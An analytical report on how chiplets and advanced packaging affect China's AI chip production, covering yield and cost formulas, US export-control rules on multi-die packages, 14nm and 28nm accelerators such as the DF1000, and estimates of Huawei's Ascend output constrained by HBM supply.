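Each step would have to succeed less than about 81% of the time before the large die came out ahead. But the simple formula flatters chiplets somewhat. Real defects tend to cluster, which spares more of the large dies. Feng and Ma use a formula that allows for this:

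yield = (1 + A × D / c)^(−c)

A lower c means more clustering. If c is 3, the 800mm² die yields 28% and the 200mm² die 69%, so the gain before other losses is about 2.5 times instead of 3.3. Spare circuits on a large die reduce the gain further.

### What assembly can waste

An AI package also contains memory, and a failed bond late in assembly can ruin parts that worked. Feng and Ma calculate the cost of good parts lost in this way, for each working package, as:

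wasted parts = value of parts × (1 / (y₂ⁿ × y₃) − 1)

Here y₂ is the yield of bonding one part to the interposer, n is the number of parts, and y₃ is the yield of bonding the interposer to the package. *Lifecycle Cost-Effectiveness Modeling for Redundancy-Enhanced Multi-Chiplet Architectures* (2026) likewise multiplies the yields of the two kinds of bond.

In an example with invented prices, a package's two compute dies and eight memory stacks are worth $3,000 in total. If each bond succeeds 99% of the time, the maker loses about $350 of good parts for each package that works. At 95%, the loss is about $2,270. A Chinese packager that loses scarce HBM this way cannot easily buy more.

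The order of assembly also affects the loss. In the cost model of *NoP Generator* (2026), the penalty for a failed step depends on the value of everything already joined, so a maker benefits from doing risky steps before adding the expensive parts. For the same reason, Feng and Ma prefer to build the package's wiring first and attach the dies last.

Their cost results also suggest that advanced packaging is a good way to get more out of expensive new silicon but a poor way to save money on cheap older silicon. In an 800mm² processor at 5nm, defective dies account for more than half the manufacturing cost, so better yield can save a lot. At 14nm, better yield saves up to 35%, but links and packaging add more than 25% with a simple substrate and more than 50% with an interposer. Going from three chiplets to five saves less than another 10% of die-defect cost.

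Each separate die also needs its own design work and masks. At 5nm, splitting an 800mm² processor in two starts to save money at about two million units. That threshold would deter many commercial companies. But Huawei cannot simply buy more 7nm wafers, so it may accept a higher total cost to get more processors from the wafers it has.

### The energy cost of links

Sending data between dies uses more energy than moving it within one. AMD's links across an ordinary package substrate used about 2 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per bit in 2017, while links over a silicon interposer can use a few tenths of a picojoule. A link that carries 1 terabyte (8 trillion bits) a second uses 16 watts at 2 picojoules per bit and 2.4 watts at 0.3.

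Those figures become 160 and 24 watts at 10 terabytes a second, the speed of the link between the two halves of Nvidia's Blackwell accelerator. A designer can therefore save on packaging by letting the dies exchange less data, but software then has to divide the work so that each die mostly uses its own memory.

### AMD's server processors

AMD's first EPYC server processor, in 2017, consisted of four identical 14nm dies. AMD estimated that they used about 10% more silicon than a single large die would have, but cost about 40% less. Its successor in 2019 combined up to eight 74mm² compute dies, which TSMC made at 7nm, with a 416mm² input/output die, which GlobalFoundries made at 14nm. In the largest version, the 14nm die made up about 41% of the silicon.

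Feng and Ma checked their model against AMD's 7nm and 12nm dies and found that chiplets could save up to half of the die cost. They noted that AMD's comparison had left out the cost of joining the dies. Packaging made up 30% of the cost of a 16-core processor, and the chiplets' cost advantage shrank as TSMC's 7nm yields improved. They assumed 0.13 defects per square centimetre at 7nm early in production. SMIC's reliance on repeated exposures suggests that its defect rate is higher, in which case it would gain more from using small dies.

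AMD's example gives less support to a large role for 28nm. Its input/output die used 14nm FinFETs, which US rules class as advanced-node, and AMD moved it to 6nm in 2022. Faster memory and network connections need faster transistors, and a big input/output die also uses a lot of power. In a chiplet design, "older" often means one or two generations behind the compute die, which for a 7nm accelerator is still not a mature node.

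### Huawei's Ascend packages

Huawei used chiplets in an AI processor before US controls cut it off from TSMC. Its original Ascend 910, presented in 2019, had a 456mm² compute die at 7nm, four HBM stacks and a separate 168mm² input/output die on an older process. The input/output die made up 27% of the logic silicon.

The later Ascend 910C uses chiplets mainly to combine advanced dies. Huawei described it in 2025 as two identical compute dies in one package with eight memory stacks. Each die performs about 376 trillion 16-bit operations a second and reads its own memory at 1.6 terabytes a second. The link between the dies carries 0.27 terabytes a second in each direction, about a sixth of the memory rate. The equivalent link in Nvidia's Blackwell is more than 18 times as fast, counting both directions.

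This modest link makes the 910C easier to assemble, but the package behaves more like two neighbouring processors than one large one. The design also saves no 7nm silicon, because doubling the computing power takes twice as many compute dies. Older-node silicon is used only in the interposer or bridges that connect the memory.

Bloomberg reported in October 2025 that a TechInsights teardown had found compute dies made by TSMC in several 910C samples. The memory was an older type of HBM from Samsung and SK Hynix. The samples thus depended on stocks of foreign parts as well as on Chinese production. Che reported in *Tech war* that Wayne Dai, the head of the Chinese chip-design company VeriSilicon, had argued years earlier that China could build up a "strategic stock" of chiplets and assemble them into more powerful processors later.

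In September 2025, Huawei described the Ascend 950PR, due in early 2026, and the 950DT, due late that year, as versions of the same processor with different types of Huawei's own HBM. The 950DT's memory was to run at 4 terabytes a second, against 1.6 for the 950PR. Huawei can thus spread the cost of one 7nm-class compute design over two products.

TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* (2026) considers smaller dies in advanced packages as a way for Chinese companies to get reasonable yields and large volumes. This might address TechInsights' doubts about large data-centre chips made on SMIC's N+3 process. The companies would still need N+3 or a similar process unless older-node dies can do the computing themselves, which some Chinese experts hope and others doubt.

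### The tools that packaging needs

Advanced packaging uses many of the same steps as chipmaking, but with larger features. To make a silicon interposer, manufacturers etch deep holes into a wafer, line them with an insulator and a thin metal layer, and fill them with copper. They print the wiring on top, grind the wafer down from the back until the copper shows, and bond the dies in place. The copper columns, called through-silicon vias, carry power and signals through the interposer. HBM uses similar columns to connect its layers.

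The tool lists in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) cover only some of this equipment:

| Step | Country-wide US licence requirement |
|---|---|
| Printing the wiring | None for dry scanners, whose resolution is too coarse for the list |
| Etching the deep holes | Yes, for fast and uniform etchers that can make holes at least ten times as deep as they are wide |
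| Lining the holes | Only for deposition tools that match one of the entries for advanced films |
| Filling the holes with copper | No entry for ordinary copper plating, though cobalt plating tools need a licence |
| Exposing the copper from the back | Yes, for certain etchers that detect when the copper appears |
| Bonding the dies | No entry |

The scanner entries apply only to machines with a resolution of 45nm or below, so neither the country-wide list nor the end-user list covers dry scanners. Interposer wiring is coarse enough for a dry scanner to print easily.

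The control on etchers is the most relevant, but it covers only tools that remove more than 7 micrometres of silicon a minute, etch to a depth that varies by no more than 2% across the wafer, and reach the ten-to-one ratio. A hole 100 micrometres deep takes about 14 minutes to etch at 7 micrometres a minute and 20 minutes at 5. Manufacturers could still make interposers with a slower tool, but at a higher cost.

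HBM is more tightly restricted. BIS counts a DRAM die with more than 3,000 through-silicon vias as advanced-node, so a fab that makes such dies comes under the end-user control. HBM shipped on its own also needs a licence for China if it delivers more than 2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre. This licence requirement does not cover memory already packaged with a processor when processing is the package's main function.

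### What Chinese packagers can do

China is much stronger in packaging than in lithography. Liao's *Inside China's Advanced Packaging Rush* describes JCET as the largest packaging company in mainland China and one of the three largest in the world, with expected revenue of 43.8 billion yuan in 2026. JCET offers packages that place dies side by side on an interposer or stack them.

Tongfu has the most direct experience with a leading foreign designer, having long packaged processors for AMD at plants including those in Suzhou, China, and Penang, Malaysia. Liao cites Chinese reports that a package of several 3nm dies passed validation in Penang. That is good evidence of Tongfu's engineering skill, but validation comes before volume production, and a plant in Malaysia can have access to customers and supplies that one in China lacks.

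SJ Semiconductor focuses on interposer-based and stacked packages, and Chinese reports describe it as one of the mainland's more mature suppliers. BIS added it and SMIC to the Entity List in December 2020, so American suppliers need a licence to sell it even an ordinary plating tool. Huatian, another large packager, is investing about 10 billion yuan in a new phase that should speed up its move to volume production of interposer-based packages.

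Chinese toolmakers supply some of the equipment. Hwatsing makes machines that polish, thin and cut wafers, and ACM Research's Shanghai company makes plating and cleaning tools. Liao still sees gaps in yield control, HBM integration, interposer capacity, advanced substrates and cooling. Liao's essay relies on Chinese industry reports, which tend to emphasise progress, so the weaknesses it lists deserve particular weight. Most of them concern making reliable packages in large numbers, and a successful sample does not show that a manufacturer can do that.

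### How US rules count several dies

Under US rules on AI chips, BIS measures the finished package. One measure, total processing performance, multiplies a processor's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. BIS adds up the scores of all the processing units in the package, and the main threshold is 4,800. By Huawei's figures, each compute die in the 910C scores 6,016 (376 × 16), and the package scores 12,032. Four dies that each scored 1,500, below the threshold, would score 6,000 as a package.

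A foundry may not know what its customer will do with a die. The customer could order dies that look harmless individually and pay another company to combine several in a package. BIS had told foundries to be suspicious of chips with HBM and more than 50 billion transistors, but later found that chips with fewer transistors could also exceed the performance thresholds. Customers could also misstate a chip's performance or place orders through shell companies.

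The January 2025 rule therefore starts from a presumption. When a foundry or packager wants to export an advanced-node logic chip, it must treat the chip as a controlled data-centre processor unless it can show otherwise. The rule gave it three ways to do so:

- An approved or authorised designer states the chip's performance, and the figures fall below the thresholds.
- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside China and other countries under a US arms embargo, and confirms that the package has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
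- An approved packager confirms the same limit.

For packages without HBM, the limit rises to 35 billion transistors for exports in 2027 and to 40 billion from 2029. BIS chose the node and the transistor count because foundries and packagers can check them more easily than performance.

The count is the combined total for all the advanced dies in a package. A company can estimate it by multiplying each die's area by the transistor density of its process. At 100 million transistors per square millimetre, a 200mm² die has 20 billion transistors and passes, but two in one package have 40 billion and fail. Adding a 28nm planar die does not change the count, as with performance density. Excluding older dies gives a designer little room to get around the controls, because they hold far fewer transistors and a package that reaches the performance threshold is still controlled.

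Chinese-owned packagers cannot join the approved list, even for plants abroad, so a foundry could not rely on Tongfu's statement of a chip's transistor count. A chip that Tongfu packages for AMD can still qualify through AMD, which BIS named an approved designer.

### The changes of 19 November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) left fewer ways to overcome the presumption for designers in countries where advanced AI chips require a licence. A transistor count from the foundry or an approved packager is no longer enough for these designers, according to *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026). Only the route through an approved or authorised designer remains. The restriction applies to companies located or ultimately headquartered in China and other countries of concern, and also covers Singapore, Malaysia,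 Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil.

According to 이, the new rule is meant to stop Chinese-funded companies in South-East Asia from dividing an AI processor into dies below the transistor limit and ordering them from Korean or Taiwanese foundries. The January 2025 rule already required a transistor count for the final package, but that check depended on foundries and packagers learning where every die would end up. Under the new rule, the deciding factor is instead the designer's identity.

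This is hard on small designers with ordinary products. A company in Singapore that wants a 12nm chip may have to seek approval from BIS, or its foundry may need a licence, even if the chip has far fewer than 30 billion transistors. 이 reported concern about lost business for Samsung's foundry and for Korean packagers. Six of these packagers, including Samsung, are among the 24 approved companies. Companies can comment on the rule until 19 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

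The presumption does not apply to a 28nm planar die, so a foundry can make an interposer or a simple input/output die for a Chinese customer without rebutting it. The rule also targets foundries outside China. If SMIC makes the compute dies and a Chinese packager joins them, no foreign company has to certify the transistor count. In that case, the main US restrictions affecting the package are on chipmaking tools and HBM.

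## Can processors made on older nodes do the AI computing themselves?

Processors made at 14nm can do the computing for many AI tasks. A Chinese company launched one in July 2026 with about a fifth of the arithmetic speed of Nvidia's Blackwell B200. The gap is much larger at 28nm. Matching one B200 would take roughly 50 to 110 dies and two to seven times the power, based on Google's first AI chip, a well-documented 28nm design. Older processors come closest to newer ones on tasks that depend on how quickly the processor can read its memory, and fall furthest behind in training.

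### Wei Shaojun's proposal

Che reported that some people in China's chip industry hoped in 2022 that 14nm chips joined with others in one package could equal a 7nm or even a 3nm chip. In a speech on 25 November 2025, Wei Shaojun, a professor at Tsinghua University, proposed bonding 14nm logic directly to 18nm DRAM, using only Chinese processes. According to *Top Chinese chip expert*, Geopolitechs' translation of the speech, he said such chips could match Nvidia's 4nm processors, use 85% less energy than traditional designs and cost 57% as much.

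Wei put the speed at 120 trillion operations a second and the efficiency at 2 trillion per watt, which implies a power draw of about 60 watts. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's hybrid-bonded AI accelerators could rival Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs*, he did not give the number format for that speed. The format matters because AI chips can work with 16-bit, 8-bit or 4-bit numbers, and on Blackwell each halving of the bits doubles the speed.

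Tom's Hardware reports that the B200 performs 10,000 trillion 4-bit operations a second at 1,200 watts. Halving the speed once for 8-bit operations and again for 16-bit operations gives 2,500 trillion. ITBear's *东方算芯DF2000* (2026) gives 360,000 trillion for a 72-processor Blackwell system, or 5,000 trillion per processor. That figure includes sparsity, a shortcut that skips some multiplications by zero, and halving it to remove sparsity also gives 2,500 trillion.

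| If Wei's figure is for | B200 speed (trillion operations a second) | B200 speed per watt | Wei's chips needed to match one B200 | Their total power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit numbers | 2,500 | 2.1 | 21 | 1,250W |
| 8-bit numbers | 5,000 | 4.2 | 42 | 2,500W |
| 4-bit numbers | 10,000 | 8.3 | 83 | 5,000W |

At 16 bits, Wei's design would therefore be about as efficient as Blackwell, though each chip would be far slower. TrendForce's *China Claims New Architecture Using 14nm Logic and 18nm DRAM* makes a similar point about speed. Chinese media reported that Wei's figures surpassed those of Nvidia's older A100, but the A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second. The claim could still be true of efficiency, since the A100 uses up to 400 watts and so performs only about 0.8 trillion operations a second per watt.

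If Wei meant 16-bit operations, the chip would have to be remarkably efficient, doing the same work as Nvidia's V100 with a fifth of the power. The V100, made on a 12nm process with the same general kind of transistor, delivered 125 trillion 16-bit operations a second at 300 watts. Better access to memory could not save that much, because reading memory took only about a tenth of the V100's power. It read 0.9 terabytes a second, which at about 4 picojoules per bit took roughly 29 watts. Most of the saving would have to come from simpler circuits, lower voltages and slower clocks.

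The 85% energy saving is also hard to reconcile with the other figures. Wei described a computing centre that performs 10²¹ operations a second, which would need 500 megawatts at 2 trillion operations a second per watt. If that is 85% less than a traditional centre uses, the traditional centre would need about 3,300 megawatts and achieve only 0.3 trillion per watt, less than half the A100's efficiency. Wei may have been comparing his design with much older processors, or counting different equipment.

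### How hybrid bonding saves energy

Hybrid bonding joins two pieces of silicon without solder. The manufacturer polishes both surfaces until they are almost perfectly flat, leaving copper pads set in an insulating oxide. When the surfaces meet, the two oxide layers stick together. Heating then makes the copper expand, so each pad fuses with the one opposite.

The pads can be much closer together than solder bumps. At a spacing of 40 micrometres, a square millimetre holds 625 connections. At 10 micrometres it holds 10,000, and at 3 micrometres about 111,000. With so many connections, the total data rate is very high even if each one runs fairly slowly.

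Short connections also take less energy. Charging a wire takes:

E = C × V²

C is the wire's capacitance, which grows with its length, and V is the voltage. A typical on-chip wire has about 0.2 picofarads of capacitance per millimetre, so at 0.8 volts a 5mm path uses about 0.64 picojoules and a 5-micrometre path uses a thousandth of that. At the shorter length, the pads and circuits at each end use more energy than the wire. Semiconductor Digest notes that bonded memory can also work without the special interface circuits that drive signals to HBM. It gives a read delay of about 40 to 80 clock cycles for bonded memory, compared with 150 to 300 for HBM.

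AMD's bonded cache memory moves data at 0.05 picojoules per bit, according to Tom's Hardware, but cache is not DRAM. Chinese engineers who bonded DRAM to logic in 2020 reported 0.88 picojoules per bit, or 45 watts at 6.4 terabytes a second. HBM at 4 picojoules per bit would use about 205 watts, although this figure includes the energy for reading the memory cells, which bonded DRAM also has to do. Bonding saves a worthwhile amount of power in moving data, but it doesn't make a 14nm multiplier more efficient.

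### The DF1000

A version of Wei's design, which Tom's Hardware called hypothetical, now exists. Dongfang Suanxin, a Shanghai company Wei founded, unveiled the DF1000 on 13 July 2026. Chen (2026), in *Nvidia’s future challenger?*, reported that the 14nm processor performs 520 trillion operations a second in BF16, a 16-bit format common in training, and reads its memory at 6.4 terabytes a second.

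The DF1000 has about 53% of the speed of Nvidia's H100 and H200 but 33% more memory bandwidth than the H200, according to TrendForce's *China's Dongfang Suanxin Unveils HBM-Free 14nm AI Chip* (2026). Matching the arithmetic speed of one B200 would take almost five DF1000s. TrendForce lists neither power use nor memory capacity, so its specifications can't confirm Wei's figure of 2 trillion operations per watt.

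The DF1000 bonds whole wafers of DRAM to whole wafers of logic, with connections less than a micrometre apart, according to 快科技's *全球首款！国产3D AI芯片发布* (2026). The company behind the chip says that stacking gives five times the bandwidth for the same memory capacity (Mujtaba, *China Develops Its First 3.5D "Infinity Chiplet" & 3D DRAM Tech*, 2026). It also sells a 64-processor system that performs 33,000 trillion BF16 operations a second. That figure is 64 times the speed of one chip, and a real program would run slower because the processors would spend some time waiting for each other.

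All these figures come from the company, whose statements about production are slightly inconsistent. At the launch, it expected shipments to begin by the end of 2026. Four days later, 东方财富网's *东方算芯展出DF1000* (2026) reported from an exhibition that volume deliveries had already started. The stand there displayed the slogan "14nm≈4nm", which is untrue for arithmetic speed because the 4nm-class H100 and H200 are almost twice as fast.

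Wei's company also hopes to keep more of the chip busy with a "software-defined" design, which rearranges the connections between circuits to suit each program. As a hypothetical example, if the H100 achieved 40% of its peak speed and the DF1000 achieved 60%, the H100's advantage would shrink from 1.9 times to about 1.3. Only independent tests on real models could show whether the DF1000 does run closer to its peak speed.

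A successor, the DF2000, was due in the last quarter of 2026, and 快科技's *全球首颗大算力3D芯片！东方算芯DF1000发布* (2026) gives the last quarter of 2027 for the DF3000. According to TrendForce, Wei acknowledged that stacking more layers often lowers yields and that poor access to advanced nodes still limits performance.

### Running models and training them

Memory bandwidth has been growing more slowly than processor speed, as Chen (2026), in *Breaking AI's memory wall*, reported. Whether that slows a particular task depends on how many operations the processor performs for each byte it reads:

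speed = the smaller of peak speed and (bandwidth × operations per byte)

When a language model writes a reply, the processor reads the model's weights (the numbers learned in training) again for every token (a word or part of a word). Each 16-bit weight is two bytes and is used in one multiplication and one addition, so serving a single user takes about one operation per byte read. If the processor serves 50 users together, it can use each weight 50 times per read, or about 50 operations per byte. Training processes thousands of tokens at once and can reach 1,000 or more operations per byte.

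The table applies the formula to 16-bit work. The DF2000's figures are ITBear's account of the company's plans.

| Processor | Peak speed | Memory bandwidth | 1 operation per byte | 50 operations per byte | 1,000 operations per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DF1000 | 520 | 6.4 TB/s | 6.4 | 320 | 520 |
| DF2000, planned | 1,000 | 15 TB/s | 15 | 750 | 1,000 |
| Nvidia H200 | 989 | 4.8 TB/s | 4.8 | 240 | 989 |
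| Nvidia B200 | 2,500 | 8 TB/s | 8 | 400 | 2,500 |

*Speeds are in trillions of operations a second.*

The DF1000 would run at 80% of the B200's speed when serving either one user or 50, and at 21% in training. The DF2000 would beat the B200 on any task that needs fewer than 125 operations per byte. But commercial services usually group many users together to lower the cost of each reply, which raises the number of operations per byte towards the range where Nvidia leads. According to ITBear, Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin system with 72 processors has a memory bandwidth of 1,580 terabytes a second, or about 22 for each processor, more than the 20 planned for the DF3000.

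The formula leaves out how much the memory can hold. A 2022 Chinese design bonded one layer of DRAM to logic and stored 64 megabits per square millimetre. At that density, an 800mm² processor would hold 6.4 gigabytes, while a B200 has up to 192 gigabytes of memory. A model with 70 billion 16-bit weights takes up 140 gigabytes, so storing it would take 22 such processors.

DRAM made on a newer process would be denser, and more layers would also add capacity. 雷峰网's *谦合益邦打造全球首款4层3D DRAM存算一体芯片* reported in August 2026 that the Chinese company Qianhe Yibang had a working chip with four DRAM layers. Smaller models also fit more easily. In DIGITIMES, Hsiao (2026) described a stacked processor from the Shanghai company Guangyu Xinchen for edge AI, which runs in devices outside data centres.

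### 14nm counts as advanced

US rules class the DF1000's 14nm logic as advanced-node, so the chip is weak evidence of what a 28nm fab can do. The end-user control applies to any Chinese fab that makes the DF1000. 快科技 reports that the DF1000 uses a Chinese supply chain from wafer production to servers, but a Chinese fab's production lines may still depend on imported scanners and deposition tools.

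The memory may be restricted too. The original 2022 rule covered fabs that made DRAM with a half-pitch of 18nm or less. BIS changed its test in December 2024, so the label "18nm" is no longer enough to tell whether the rule covers a fab.

Moving from 14nm to 28nm also means returning to planar transistors, which leak more current and need a higher voltage for the same speed. The case for using 28nm processors for AI computing has to be based on chips that engineers have made at or near that node.

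### Measured results at 22nm, 28nm and 55nm

In 2023, researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences described Zhejiang, a "Big Chip" that joins 16 chiplets made at 22nm, each with 16 general-purpose cores. They thought the design could grow to 100 chiplets and 1,600 cores. Zhejiang is good evidence that Chinese engineers can connect many older-node dies, but weak evidence about AI performance. General-purpose cores do far less arithmetic per watt than an accelerator, and the researchers did not publish the chip's speed on AI tasks.

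Jouppi and colleagues at Google reported in 2017 that the company's first Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), a 28nm chip, could perform 92 trillion 8-bit operations a second on a die no larger than 331mm². It drew about 40 watts under load, with a design limit of 75. The TPU ran Google's models 15 to 30 times as fast as the processors it was compared with, including an Nvidia chip also made at 28nm. Slow memory limited four of the six programs tested, and Jouppi's team estimated that faster memory would have roughly tripled the chip's speed.

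Compute-in-memory chips save energy by doing arithmetic inside the memory array. In 2021, TSMC engineers measured 89 trillion 4-bit operations per second per watt, and 16.3 trillion per second per square millimetre, on a 22nm test circuit. At those rates, about 610mm² of 22nm silicon could match a B200's 4-bit speed using only 112 watts. But the test circuit was 0.2mm² and stored 64 kilobits. Holding 70 billion 4-bit weights at the same density would take about 860,000mm², the area of about twelve 300mm wafers. A smaller chip would have to keep loading weights from outside, and the measured efficiency does not include the energy for that.

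The 2022 design with 64 megabits per square millimetre came from Alibaba's research arm and its partners, who used 55nm logic. It had a bandwidth of 2.4 gigabytes a second per square millimetre and processed 184 queries a second per watt in a recommendation system. Recommendation suits such a chip unusually well because it involves looking up a lot of stored data and doing little arithmetic with it.

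### Matching a B200 with 28nm silicon

The TPU performs 23 trillion operations a second when both inputs are 16-bit integers, a quarter of its 8-bit speed. This is a rough measure of the penalty for 16-bit arithmetic. Integer arithmetic is simpler than BF16, so the 16-bit comparison somewhat favours the TPU.

| | Dies | Total silicon | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| One Nvidia B200 | 2 | About 1,600mm² | 1,200W |
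| TPUs with the same 8-bit speed | 54 | Up to 18,000mm² | 2,200–4,100W |
| TPUs with the same 16-bit speed | 109 | Up to 36,000mm² | 4,300–8,200W |

*The lower power figure uses the TPU's measured load and the higher one its design limit.*

The 28nm processors need 11 to 23 times as much silicon as the B200. Their power figure excludes fast memory and the links between dies, while the B200's 1,200 watts partly covers both. On the other hand, the TPU's main multiplying unit took up only about a quarter of its area, and a designer today could probably fit in more arithmetic. The comparison shows roughly how large the penalty is, but it can't predict a particular product.

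The gap narrows when memory bandwidth limits the task. At 50 operations per byte read from memory, a B200 can use only 400 trillion of its 2,500 trillion 16-bit operations a second. Seventeen or 18 TPUs could match that with 700 to 1,300 watts, if each had Alibaba's kind of bonded DRAM. Together they would hold only about 46 gigabytes, so a 140-gigabyte model would need 53 TPUs just to store it. Those 53 would have a combined bandwidth of about 42 terabytes a second, five times the B200's, and could answer a single user very quickly.

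This design is hypothetical and combines results from two unrelated chips. Still, it suggests that 28nm logic could plausibly run models for small groups of users, though the full penalty in the table would apply to a large shared service or a training run.

### When cheap electricity is enough

The silicon would be cheap. SMIC's revenue averaged about $2,400 per 300mm-equivalent wafer across all its products in the third quarter of 2026. A wafer has room for two to four times the silicon in the table's 28nm rows, so the raw silicon to match one B200 would cost roughly $600 to $1,200 before losses from defects. Packaging, testing and mounting 54 to 109 dies would probably cost much more.

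The extra electricity is affordable too. To match a B200's 16-bit speed, the 28nm processors need about 3 to 7 kilowatts more power. At an assumed price of 6 US cents per kilowatt-hour, that extra power costs $6,600 to $14,600 over four years of continuous use, less than the tens of thousands of dollars a Blackwell processor costs. A Chinese buyer who can't get a Blackwell at any price has even more reason to pay for the electricity.

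Expanding the power supply is harder than expanding the budget for it. Excluding cooling and networking, one gigawatt could run about 830,000 B200s, but 28nm processors using the same power would do the 16-bit work of only 120,000 to 230,000 B200s. An operator with spare capacity near a dam or a coal plant can accept this inefficiency, but one with a fixed grid connection would lose most of the computing it could get from B200s.

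Heat is not a problem for a single 28nm die. The TPU gives off at most 0.23 watts per square millimetre, compared with about 0.75 for the B200. Heat becomes a problem when engineers stack dies to keep the links between them short. Four stacked TPUs would give off up to 0.9 watts per square millimetre, and heat from the lower ones would have to pass through those above. DRAM in the same stack would need refreshing more often, because it loses data faster as it warms up. Spreading the dies out solves this but makes the links longer.

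How much the links matter depends on the calculation. Suppose N dies share the multiplication of two n × n matrices, with each die computing one square block of the result. Each needs about 2n²/√N numbers as input, so the total is:

numbers moved = 2n² × √N

With matrices 8,192 numbers wide, 100 dies have to move a total of about 2.7 gigabytes at 16 bits per number. To finish as quickly as a B200, they have to move it in 0.44 milliseconds, or at about 6 terabytes a second. At 2 picojoules per bit, that takes about 100 watts, a small fraction of the power the dies use. If the matrices are only 1,024 numbers wide, the required rate is eight times as high and the links use nearly 800 watts. Training with large matrices could therefore work within one group of dies, but smaller calculations would leave many of them idle.

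Large training runs also need many such groups to work together. Replacing 100,000 B200s would take about 11 million 28nm dies. If each B200 or 28nm die failed on average once in 50 years, the B200 system would have a failure about every four hours and the 28nm system about every two and a half minutes. Spare dies and frequent saves of the training state could limit the damage, but at that rate the 28nm system would have to keep training through failures instead of stopping to recover from each one.

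## Does more mature-node capacity mean more AI chips?

More mature-node capacity adds little to China's current AI chip output, because the main limit is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which 28nm logic fabs do not make. About 300 immersion scanners in China can do 7nm work, and three to ten of them could probably print all the dies that Huawei reportedly planned for 2026. Growth at 28nm matters more for later years, because it adds scanners and other tools that chipmakers could move to AI chips once memory is easier to get.

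### How many Ascend chips does Huawei make?

Estimates of Huawei's AI chip output in 2025 range from 200,000 to 1 million. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, gave Congress the lowest estimate in June 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025). *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, by Patel, Kourabi and colleagues at SemiAnalysis (2025), puts the number at about 800,000. The highest estimate comes from a report, reviewed by The Wire China, that Nvidia gave the US government while arguing for permission to sell more chips to China.

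IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* relayed a Bloomberg report of Huawei's production target. The research institute Epoch AI has since modelled Huawei's output based on the company's memory supply.

| Source of the figure | Year | Number | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kessler | 2025 | 200,000 or fewer | Capacity to produce Ascend chips |
| Patel and colleagues | 2025 | 805,000 | Ascend chips shipped, including those with dies from TSMC |
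| Epoch AI | 2025 | 800,000 | Ascend chips produced |
| Nvidia | 2025 | 1 million | AI chips sold by Huawei |
| Huawei's reported target | 2026 | 600,000 | 910C chips only |
| Huawei's reported target | 2026 | Up to 1.6 million | Dies for all Ascend chips |
| Epoch AI | 2026 | 1.5 million | Ascend chips of all types |

Kessler spoke of "production capacity", according to *Huawei's Advanced AI Chip Capacity Assessed at Only 200,000/Year*. If he meant what Chinese fabs could make, his figure leaves out the more than 2.9 million Ascend dies that Huawei had obtained from TSMC in violation of US export controls. Lennart Heim, an independent researcher, asked in The Wire China why Huawei would go to TSMC if it could make that many chips itself. But Patel and colleagues rejected the 200,000 figure. They thought SMIC alone could print enough dies in 2025 for about 1 million 910Cs and almost half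 a million of the older 910B. The two sides therefore disagree about how much SMIC can make as well as about what to count.

The figures near 800,000 fit the evidence better, but they are less independent than they look. Epoch AI takes some of its inputs from SemiAnalysis, and Nvidia's report contained no new modelling and cited SemiAnalysis among other sources. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire used 800,000 as a deliberately high case and called it double the highest public estimates, although SemiAnalysis had published its figure of 805,000 about three months earlier.

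US officials also seem to have raised their estimates quickly. In December 2025, the House Select Committee on China (2025) cited a press report about the decision to let Nvidia sell its H200 to China. According to that report, officials had considered estimates that capacity for the 910C would reach "a few million" in 2026.

The reported target for 2026 is 1.6 million dies, while Epoch AI's figure is 1.5 million chips. The 910C and the newer Ascend 950 each contain two compute dies, so the target would be enough for at most 800,000 of these chips. Epoch AI's figure would require 3 million dies, almost twice the target, though some of them may still come from the TSMC stock.

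Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's 2026 output will have the computing power of 880,000 Nvidia H100s, less than 4% of what Nvidia will produce. In *AI and the American Dream*, Feith (2026) gave the Senate a lower estimate from the Institute for Progress, equivalent to 62,000 to 160,000 Nvidia B300s. Epoch AI rates a B300 as 6.75 times as fast as Huawei's Ascend 950, so that range equals roughly 420,000 to 1.1 million Ascend 950s.

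### Memory is the main limit

Epoch AI built its 2026 estimate by matching each type of chip to a source of memory:

| Chip | Number in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory that is not HBM, possibly from CXMT |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, mostly stockpiled before US controls |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | HBM from CXMT and a smaller Chinese maker, XMC |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

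Only 16% of the chips would use Chinese HBM. Huawei describes the 950PR's memory as its own kind of HBM, but Epoch AI thinks it is closer to LPDDR, the low-power memory in phones. In a purported photograph of the chip, the memory sits too far from the compute dies to be HBM. The 950PR's memory has half the bandwidth of the 910C's, which matters less when a model is processing a prompt than when it is generating a reply.

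Patel and colleagues expected CXMT to make only about 2 million HBM stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. They calculated that Huawei could make more than 5 million with unlimited HBM, but predicted that without more foreign HBM it would make fewer than 1 million Ascends in 2026. If Epoch AI is right, Huawei has passed that number mainly by using slower memory. The HBM shortage therefore limits Huawei's output of its best chips more than its total output.

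Prices support this account. China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026) relayed a Reuters report in September that Huawei had raised the indicated price of a 950DT card by 20% to 50% in two months, to more than $37,000. Its rival Cambricon had raised the price of its next chip by 20% to 30%. In November, Stan's *HBM smuggling* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that Huawei had asked some customers to find their own HBM. A broker in Shenzhen said one recent type of HBM cost about $4,000 a unit, up from several hundred dollars a year before. The 96-gigabyte version of the 950DT has four HBM stacks, so at that price its memory alone would cost about $16,000.

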